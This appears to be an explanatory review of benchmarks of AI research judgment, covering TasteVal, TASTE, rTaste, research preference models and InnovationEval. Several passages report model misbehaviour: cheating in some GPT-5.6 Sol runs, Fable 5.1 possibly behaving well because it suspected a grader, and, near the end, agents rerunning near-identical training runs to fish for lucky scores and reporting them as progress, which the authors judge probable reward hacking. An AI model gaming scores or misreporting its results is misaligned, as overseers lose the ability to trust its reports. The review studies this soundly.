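
| Model's final score | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's time to the same score | 1.25 hours | 4 hours | 40 hours |
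| Compute multiplier | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The first doubling of the final score roughly triples the compute multiplier, while the second multiplies it by ten. If each doubling of the score takes 14.6 months, the compute multiplier doubles about every nine months in the first period and every four and a half in the second. The multiplier grows faster only because the models' final scores, which are still doubling at the same rate, have reached the part of the curve where the expert needs many hours for a small gain.

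The real results look much like this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier fourfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, while the compute multiplier rose about eightfold. This arithmetic is simplified, since the tasks have different curves and the strongest models are measured against Opus 5. It also can't rule out some real acceleration in the final scores. The test for a break in the performance multiplier gave a p-value of 0.12, but it may have been too weak to detect one.

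The compute multiplier is still the more useful number for a company that is short of chips, because reaching the same result in half the hours frees the other half. But extrapolating the three-month doubling time is risky, because it depends partly on how quickly returns diminish on these eight tasks. Returns may diminish more slowly, or much faster, in research at a leading company.

### What the models do with their budget

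Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, half as many as the experts, but the models included more in each experiment. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. As a result, Fable 5.1 rarely gave up on an idea halfway and generally cancelled an experiment only when the program had a bug. It cancelled an average of 0.6 experiments per run, compared with more than five for the experts.

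Newer models make progress for longer. Older ones such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. After 30 GPU hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved the test score of their selected submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, by contrast, the stronger models repeated borderline results, perhaps because each run was short and the rules required eight runs to claim a record.

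A repeat can use an hour or more of a 40-hour budget, so skipping it isn't always a mistake. In larger experiments, however, a false conclusion can send later work in the wrong direction. Surprisingly, models could outperform the experts despite being worse at something so basic. The published results don't show whether the models made up for it with better initial ideas or whether the mistake has little effect on the hidden test score.

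Opus 5's multiplier rose with reasoning effort, from 0.58 at low to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a scaffold that made the model write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. On six of the tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at maximum effort, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. It also cost 53% more. The transcripts show that with the scaffold, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop, and it searched the literature much more widely.

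A good supervisor would recommend these habits, and the model could evidently adopt them when it had to keep thinking. If more thinking improves experimental judgment, a company short of chips for experiments could get more out of each experiment by using more compute for inference (running the model). Part of the compute saved on experiments would then go to inference instead.

### Predicting what an experiment will show

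A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. They gave each model the task, the earlier experiments with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then had it predict that experiment's validation score.

They divided each prediction's error by the average change in score from one experiment to the next earlier in the run. If scores had changed by 0.04 on average and a prediction was wrong by 0.02, the scaled error was 0.5. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few terrible guesses wouldn't dominate the average. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.56.

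Even the best possible predictions would have an error of at least 0.21, because training involves randomness. This estimate comes from running 24 of the experiments nine more times each. It doesn't account for differences in how the Coder might carry out the same description, so the true minimum is probably higher.

The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the floor, which puts their average error near 0.4. Progress has been slow, at roughly 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted curve continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The compute multiplier has risen much faster, possibly because a researcher doesn't need to predict exact scores. Knowing which of two experiments is more promising may be enough, and this test doesn't measure that directly.

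### No inventions, from models or people

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether any of the winning methods were new. They had Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. The third column applies the classes to the sample data project and is only an illustration.

| Class | Definition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | Adjusting the threshold of a standard quality filter |
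| Composed | Combines published components in a new way | Joining that filter to a published rule for balancing languages |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published component | Redesigning how the filter judges a page |
| Invented | Has a structural component that isn't in the literature | A new principle for selecting documents |

None of the 540 counted as Invented. Neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, which included ideas the models had tried and dropped. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and above that level most were Composed. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified submission in 30.

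None of the experts' submissions were Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. With only 24 expert runs, that 8% is probably about two submissions. The comparison therefore gives no sign that people were more original than the best models on these tasks. It is equally possible that 40 GPU hours on a well-studied kind of problem is a poor setting for invention, and that a good combination of known parts is the sensible thing to try. An AI judge with a search engine may also be too quick to find a precedent.

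Given this result, the 2.3-fold advantage shows only that Opus 5.5 chooses and combines known techniques more efficiently than the best of a few experts on tasks where those techniques are enough. If AI research eventually runs short of known techniques to combine, a high multiplier on these tasks may not carry over to it.

### Is this taste or metric optimization?

David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both machine-learning researchers, have objected that the benchmark measures metric optimization. The objection has considerable merit, because every task is scored on a fixed metric and the Researcher can check its score as often as the budget allows. It never has to ask whether the metric is worth improving or whether a better score answers the original question. The benchmark would give no credit to a scientist who decided that the sample project wasn't worth doing.

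But optimizing a metric can take judgment when a model can run only about 24 experiments. It has to decide what caused a disappointing score and which test to spend the next hour or two on. GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 had the same Coder, so the difference in their results comes from these decisions.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a clear metric matters. In "messy" versions of four of the tasks, they told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. They also removed the validation data, so the model had to work out from the description what counted as success and build its own measure of it.

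| Model | Metric available | Metric withheld | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |

Withholding the metric roughly halved the compute multiplier for both models. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the intervals for the share of the multiplier that remained run from 19% to 104% for Opus 5 and from 13% to 110% for Opus 4.5. The experts had the metric in the comparison runs and might have lost just as much without it, so 0.54 and 0.057 are lower bounds on how the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

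With no metric to work from, both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a missing metric takes research judgment, and Opus 5, the newer model, was better at it. But both models lost a similar proportion of their multiplier, so the experiment gives no evidence that the gap in performance between clear and unclear goals is closing.

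Pfau and Hadfield-Menell's objection is therefore strongest against the word "taste", which suggests a much broader ability than the eight tasks require. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the results. Even the messy tasks have a correct score, though, and somebody else has decided that it matters.

Models can also optimize a metric by cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this seems to have had little effect on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn found cheating in 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in none by Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. They attribute this partly to careful wording and a restricted environment. Fable 5.1 may have behaved well partly because it suspected someone was checking. In about half of the 16 runs Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, it mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" that might disqualify its work, and it usually took the stricter reading of the rules.

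### How closely judgment follows general capability

The compute multiplier also began to rise faster relative to the ECI at GPT-5.2, which scores 153.5 on the index. From there, it doubled every 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 8.8). Part of this change may again come from the shape of the experts' curve, because this comparison uses the same compute multiplier.

The rule works less well for individual models than for the overall trend. In the ECI scores that Lee reported for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra was four points above GPT-5.6 Sol and two above Fable 5.1. At one doubling per 4.6 points, Astra's multiplier should be about 1.8 times Sol's and 1.35 times Fable's, but it was 2.7 times Sol's and slightly lower than Fable's. The errors on both scales are large enough that this doesn't refute the rule, but the rule isn't reliable enough to replace measuring a particular model's experimental judgment.

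Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into two models of an intelligence explosion. For one model, they used settings from August 2026, which are already outdated because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their own forecasts in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Biases in both directions

The main reason to think the benchmark overstates AI's judgment is that its tasks are easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random error. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their own tasks on METR's 16 messiness factors and got an average of 7.5, about twice the 3.7 for METR's original suite. But they acknowledge that the factors their tasks lack, such as an unclear measure of progress and having to coordinate with other agents, are among the most important in research at leading companies.

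Another problem is that every experiment runs on a single H100, while companies test ideas on far larger clusters, where a method that works on a small model can fail. The benchmark could also underestimate how fast models' advantage grows, because it measures experiments run one after another, while companies run many at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think the advantage would probably grow faster with parallel experiments, but they have not measured this.

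The cost comparison, by contrast, favors Opus 5.5 more clearly. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the GPU and all the supporting models. An average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary at $119 an hour. For the price of one expert run, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times or let it think for much longer. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout, so METR's expenditure horizon has no finite value there. Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to get the best out of either the Researcher or the Coder, and a better scaffold might raise the models' scores further.

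These savings matter most when a company already knows what it wants to improve. They could even make poor problem selection more expensive, because cheap researchers would carry out more projects that weren't worth starting. If problem selection, which the benchmark leaves out, improves more slowly than experimental judgment, the three-month doubling time will overstate how fast research judgment as a whole improves.

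*IdeaTaste* suggests that the missing part may not divide neatly into choosing problems and choosing methods. Its agents had the most trouble with concrete approaches, which are closer to what Opus 5.5 did better than the experts in *TasteVal*. They also fell well short in the literature they cited. One likely reason for the difference is that a model in *TasteVal* can try an approach, see a score and adjust, whereas an agent in *IdeaTaste* has to commit to a proposal before any experiment has been run. A model could be very good at learning from results and still be a poor judge of which idea to test first.

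## Judging research proposals before the results are known: TASTE and rTaste

Someone choosing which research project to start may not see any results for months. To test how well a model makes this kind of choice, testers need a right answer to compare with the model's. They can get one by asking experienced researchers or by running the experiments.

Experts can judge almost anything about a proposal, including whether its question matters, but they often disagree and may be wrong. Running the experiment gives a result that doesn't depend on their opinions, but it takes time and compute, and even a clear result doesn't show that the question was worth asking. A model could do well when scored against expert judgments and badly when scored against experimental results, or the reverse.

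### How TASTE turns opinions into an answer key

TASTE relies on expert opinion because much AI safety research concerns risks from future systems, so there is often no result to check yet. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions could have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of filtering left 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One of them would test whether a model can use side effects such as delays to get better at evading the software that monitors it.

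Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (an idea typical of a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence.

The first round of scores would have made a very poor answer key. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared the preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments with a large difference in score:

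| Preferences included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

The last figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons. To get a larger set, the researchers also compared proposals written for different questions, which brought the total to 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of those pairs, so they limited every proposal to ten. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

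Human performance on the final set was hard to estimate, since often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead took each proposal's score from someone who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the answer. The higher-scoring proposal matched the answer 77% of the time, excluding ties. If they had removed different surplus pairs, the estimate could have ranged from 70% to 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

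### The best model is close to chance

A model that guessed would be right half the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Agreement with the researchers' choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

The evaluation did not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

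Even Fable 5's score could be luck. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored one proposal at a time, which is some evidence against luck. But all of these tests use the same 92 pairs.

Some of the models' errors seem to come from misunderstanding the task. When two proposals answered the same question, models often favoured the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised its score on the same-question pairs to 47%, but there were only 18 such pairs.

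The models also seem to choose by different criteria than the researchers. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their importance ratings, but the researchers' choices had little relation to those ratings. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, while the models' choices had little relation to novelty. So the models could recognize a quality that the researchers seemed to value, but it had little effect on their choices. Better instructions or training might change that. These results don't show that the researchers' priorities were right.

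### What filtering for agreement leaves out

TASTE excludes most of the possible comparisons between proposals. Four researchers compared three proposals for each of 45 questions, which gives about 540 possible comparisons between proposals for the same question. Only 19 met the requirements for confidence and difference in score. Many of the excluded comparisons were between proposals of similar quality, which are probably closer to the choices that research managers find difficult.

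An AI model classified 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and removing such mistakes improves the answer key. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Both are real differences in research judgment. A bold proposal that divides experts is less likely to produce a clear answer than an obviously weak one.

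The filters don't remove every controversial pair. In 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that the answer key marks as worse. Three researchers supplied 79 of the answers, and one of them supplied 38. A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with one person's taste.

The comparison between models and researchers also favours the researchers, because they discussed the proposals and revised their scores, while the models did not. Before the discussion, the researchers barely beat chance. When a reader raised this, Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Without the four proposals that appear most often, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5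 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. This is fairly weak evidence that people have better judgment than Fable 5, and it is not evidence about the newer models.

### Ideas that look better than they turn out

Experts may also favour ideas that look good on paper. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in the fellowship programme's real selection. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues took the middling result as a sign partly that models can produce good proposals and partly of how little a quick review can detect.

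In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such ratings change after researchers carry out the ideas. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from that study, without saying where it came from. The participants spent about 100 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing the source of the ideas.

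| Score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which shows that the AI ideas had been overrated. They ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that final difference isn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

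Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives, used too much compute or lacked proper comparisons. In six of the AI projects, participants had also replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, which made the work less impressive. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

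Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the study is weak evidence about how good current models' ideas are. It is better evidence about reviewers, whose scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. This casts doubt on using expert opinion as an answer key. The judgments in TASTE, which experts discussed and were confident in, may predict results better, but Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals to check. The later scores in Si and colleagues' study are also opinions, though based on much more information.

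### Why finished papers are a poor substitute

Few testers can arrange 100 hours of expert work per idea. An approach that needs less work is to take finished papers, hide the results and ask a model which idea did better. *TastyBench*, an early test of this kind from 2025, used 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). It ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations in the 15 months after publication. Models read short summaries without results and chose between pairs of ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at predicting the ranking.

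A low score on *TastyBench* doesn't necessarily mean poor research judgment. Every paper in the test came from a project that succeeded well enough to publish, and each paper already had at least 20 citations. A researcher who could always tell which ideas would fail, but not which successes would become popular, would save a company a lot of compute and still score no better than chance. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and compute. Nobody measured how well people do on the test.

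Hindsight can also make a test too easy. Authors write the introduction and methods of a paper after seeing the results, so the text can reveal what worked. When *TastyBench* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro these full sections, the correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.525. A newer model may also have memorized which papers became famous, in which case its score would measure memory as well as judgment.

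Benchmark results avoid the problems with citations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trains small models to predict which idea scored higher. But leaderboards also leave out most failed ideas, so the training data contains few examples of proposals that a model should learn to reject.

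### rTaste runs every proposal

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided this problem by trying every idea, including those the models ranked lowest. Kanke gave six models seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, too recent to have much follow-up work. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments as a single copy and another five as a team of several copies. The models could search the literature and read the paper's code, but had to choose their own questions. One company's system refused the requests for one set of five, which left 415 experiments.

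Each proposal included a threshold, such as an improvement of at least five percentage points. Before any experiment ran, the model estimated the probability that the result would meet the threshold and ranked its five proposals by how much they were worth pursuing. Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then wrote the code for each experiment, which was limited to 45 minutes on one graphics chip. Kanke reran the code on a fresh machine, and three AI auditors judged the results.

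Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. An experiment counted as sound if it followed the proposal and produced valid evidence, valuable if it scored at least 2 out of 3 for research value, and new if AI judges found no close match in the literature.

A proposed experiment can easily be new when the original paper is only weeks old, so Kanke also asked AI reviewers whether each experiment went beyond checking or explaining the paper's own results, and whether most researchers in the field would fail to think of it. Only 73 of the 194 met this stricter standard, and they made up 18% of everything the models proposed. On one paper, all eight sets of proposals from the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's argument.

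| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone / team) | Non-obvious and beyond the paper | Results that passed the threshold | Forecast error (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 / 3.71 | 42 of 70 | 30% | 0.169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 / 3.14 | 10 of 65 | 48% | 0.199 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 / 3.29 | 42 of 70 | 20% | 0.120 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 / 2.86 | 7 of 70 | 55% | 0.222 |
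| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 / 2.00 | 13 of 70 | 29% | 0.251 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 / 1.00 | 12 of 70 | 38% | 0.189 |

The third column includes experiments that weren't sound, valuable or new. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were far more likely than the Claude models to propose something unexpected. But the reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the Claude models' experiments, so the unusual ideas weren't clearly better.

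The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Astra's low score partly reflects how rarely its results passed. If a fraction $p$ of results pass, somebody who always forecasts $p$ gets a Brier score of

$$p(1-p).$$

If Astra had always forecast its own pass rate, its error would have been 0.16. Its real forecasts reduced that error by about 25%. By the same comparison, the reduction was about 20% for Opus 5.5 and about 10% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Luna did worse than it would have by always forecasting its own pass rate.

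Passing a threshold is also a poor measure of success, because the models chose their own thresholds. In one case, four sets included nearly the same experiment, and all four produced evidence for the same hypothesis. Three had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. Half of all the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still produced informative evidence.

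A model's reading and searching did not measurably improve its forecasts either. Kanke gave a fresh copy of each model only the paper and the five written proposals, and the copy's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the model that wrote the proposals. This may be because each proposal had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out, so it left out little that the proposing model knew.

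### Why the rankings were not shown to help

The experiment that a model ranked highest was not clearly more likely to be the auditors' favourite than the first one it had written down. The difference was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. The top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite of the five in 38% of sets, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick.

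The two methods often pick the same experiment, because the models tended to rank their proposals in the order they had written them. In 47% of the sets, the top-ranked experiment was the first one written. The methods therefore picked different experiments in only about 44 of the 83 sets, too few to detect a modest benefit from ranking.

The order in which a model writes its experiments may also reflect judgment, since a model that thinks of its best idea first has made a good choice before being asked to rank anything. But Kanke's results suggest that the models may have been choosing safe experiments, and that the auditors liked these because they tended to give clear evidence. The first experiment in a set was an obvious follow-up 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. Results also passed the threshold more often for the models' first choices than for their last.

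All of these judgments came from AI models, and two of the three auditors were also among the models that Kanke tested. The auditors detected serious errors reasonably well. When Kanke had another model insert a known defect into ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and wrongly flagged none of the originals. But they agreed only moderately about research value and poorly about whether an experiment had followed its proposal.

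Human auditors might have had different favourites from rTaste's AI auditors, but Kanke had no human results for comparison. In TASTE, researchers preferred novel proposals more than models did, and in rTaste the AI auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher. If models share a preference for safe ideas, a model's choices could match the auditors' without being good. The models were also told that every experiment would run, so nothing depended on their rankings.

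### Letting a model decide what runs

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) put a model's choices to practical use. A research preference model compares programs that nobody has run yet and picks the most promising. They prompted an existing model, Qwen3.6-27B, with the candidates' plans and code and the scores of earlier attempts, without training it specially for the task.

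They tested it on 20 machine-learning tasks, allowing 24 hours on one chip for each. At every step, an agent wrote 15 candidate programs, the preference model compared them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner ran. A second version could first spend five minutes on pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data. In the table, a score of 1 equals the best published result, and the last column is calculated from the scores.

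| How the agent chose a candidate | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| Preference model, reading only | 0.711 | 42% |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 | 100% |

The final row is idealized because Foster and colleagues did not count the time spent on the rejected candidates. Both preference models reached the random method's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. The improvement is barely statistically significant, and all the results come from one scaffold and one model.

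The pilot experiments greatly improved accuracy. On pairs of candidates from earlier runs, GPT-5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better one between 65% and 67% of the time by reading alone. Combining all three raised this to 69%. A five-minute pilot raised it to 79%, and a four-hour pilot to 84%. Where a quick trial is informative, a company may not need a model with excellent judgment about untested ideas. Such judgment would matter more for methods whose benefits appear only in very large training runs.

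Foster and colleagues asked for comparisons because models were unreliable at predicting exact scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested such predictions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues measured how useful these predictions are. They had models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs from eight past data-science contests, then asked five models to predict each new score from the old score, the proposed change and the code.

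| Model | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Correct direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column, the square root of $R^2$, estimates how much an agent would gain by running the idea with the highest predicted result, as a fraction of what it would gain by running the best idea. Both gains are relative to an average idea, and the estimate assumes that predictions and results follow a bell curve. All the models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

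These results may overstate how well models can judge ideas in real research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would worsen the score, and it is probably easier to tell a harmful change from a helpful one than to choose between two changes that both look helpful. The contests were also public, so the models may have read about what worked in them.

Experience with similar experiments may improve a model's choice of proposals more than switching to a better model does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments in training and running language models. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its predicted ranking and the real one by 0.27. When the model chose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with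 this knowledge, and 11.6% larger with knowledge from other settings. Leading AI companies have private records of many more experiments, so their models may be better at choosing between proposals than tests by outsiders suggest.

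## InnovationEval: rediscovering a training method the model has not seen

The models in *rTaste* proposed small follow-up experiments to a given paper. A model could do this well and still never invent a method that other researchers would want to use. Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with InnovationEval, an evaluation for Epoch AI. It gives an agent a goal that human researchers recently reached and measures how close the agent gets without having seen their solution.

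Each agent had to find a better method of post-training, the stage in which developers train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. With 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, it had to think of an approach, write the code, analyze the results, and continue until it succeeded or gave up. Owen and Bye then divided its improvement over a strong existing baseline by the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans developed. *TasteVal*'s performance multiplier uses the experts' results in much the same way.

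The comparison measures invention only if the model's training data end before SDPO's publication in January 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 met this condition. Models with a later cutoff were likely trained on the SDPO paper, so the test quickly becomes outdated. Newer models that probably had this problem came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up.

InnovationEval is still a fixed-score task, and the agent doesn't choose the problem. But the agent has to work out what is wrong with existing training methods, which leaves it a lot of freedom.

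### How SDPO works

In the usual kind of post-training for science or programming, a model answers each question several times and a program marks the answers right or wrong. A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average for its group:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = r_i - \bar{r}.$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. Every token in a right answer gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, even in steps that were fine. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

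Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, wanted to use more of the available information. A failed program often produces an error message, and a model that reads the message can often find its mistake. SDPO therefore computes how likely the same model would have been to write each token $y_t$ of its answer if it had already seen the feedback $f$ along with the question $x$. The model with the feedback acts as a teacher for the model without it:

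$$A_t^{\text{SDPO}} = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In one of their examples, a model writes code that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is that it shouldn't include *n*. Suppose the model gave the "+ 1" in its code a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. The advantage is then ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training strongly reduces that token's probability. Tokens whose probability hasn't changed get an advantage of zero. If the only feedback is right or wrong, the model reads a correct answer from the same group instead.

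SDPO outscored GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6% on science questions and tool use, and by 48.8% to 41.2% on programming contests. Researchers had already published its main ideas, which were training a model to match a stronger teacher's probabilities and prompting a model to correct itself using feedback. The agents in InnovationEval had probably encountered both, so in principle they could have combined them.

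### Two failed attempts and three with help

Sol was the only one of the first two models to improve on the baseline, apparently by copying methods it already knew.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | What the agent did | Share of SDPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Adapted earlier methods | 35%, or 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Proposed a technique that didn't help | About 2% |
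| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | Partly reimplemented SDPO | Highest of all, but below 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Tried SDPO and gave up on it | Below 100% |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Had the paper's text | Worked from the paper | Below 100% |

The 35% figure is generous, because Sol's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. This correction is reasonable, since gains from extra training time can easily be mistaken for gains from a better method. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, for example, GRPO raised one model's score on biology questions from 35.1% after one hour of training to 59.9% after five.

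The figure for Fable 5 comes from the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026). If SDPO's gain were the 3.6 percentage points on science and tool use, 15% of it would be about half a point and 2% would be less than a tenth of a point, both hard to tell from chance.

### How reruns turn luck into a higher score

Both agents had claimed more. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, and according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026) they submitted the best result for each dataset. Picking the best of many results rewards luck, as it did in the speedrun. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $k$ runs is

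$$\mu + m_k\,\sigma,$$

where $m_k$ grows slowly with the number of runs. Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments give an idea of the size of the effect. Repeated runs there had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and SDPO's gain was 7.6 points. An agent with no new method at all could expect these results:

| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from luck, in points | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
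| Share of SDPO's gain | 0% | 10% | 20% | 26% | 32% |

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes this worse. With five equally noisy datasets, an agent that had to submit a single run for all of them would gain less than half as much from luck, because good luck on some datasets would be partly canceled by bad luck on others.

Hübotter and colleagues also reported each method's highest score during training, but they did this for both SDPO and GRPO, so most of the benefit cancels. The agents' extra runs benefited only their own methods and used up compute that could have gone to new ideas. A science run in the SDPO paper took 24 GPU-hours, so the whole budget would cover 125 such runs.

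The agents acknowledged in their transcripts that reruns would falsely raise the score. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task), but can't tell how far it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Poor statistical understanding seems an unlikely explanation. Evidently, a model can have the experimental judgment to recognize that a result is noise and still report it as progress.

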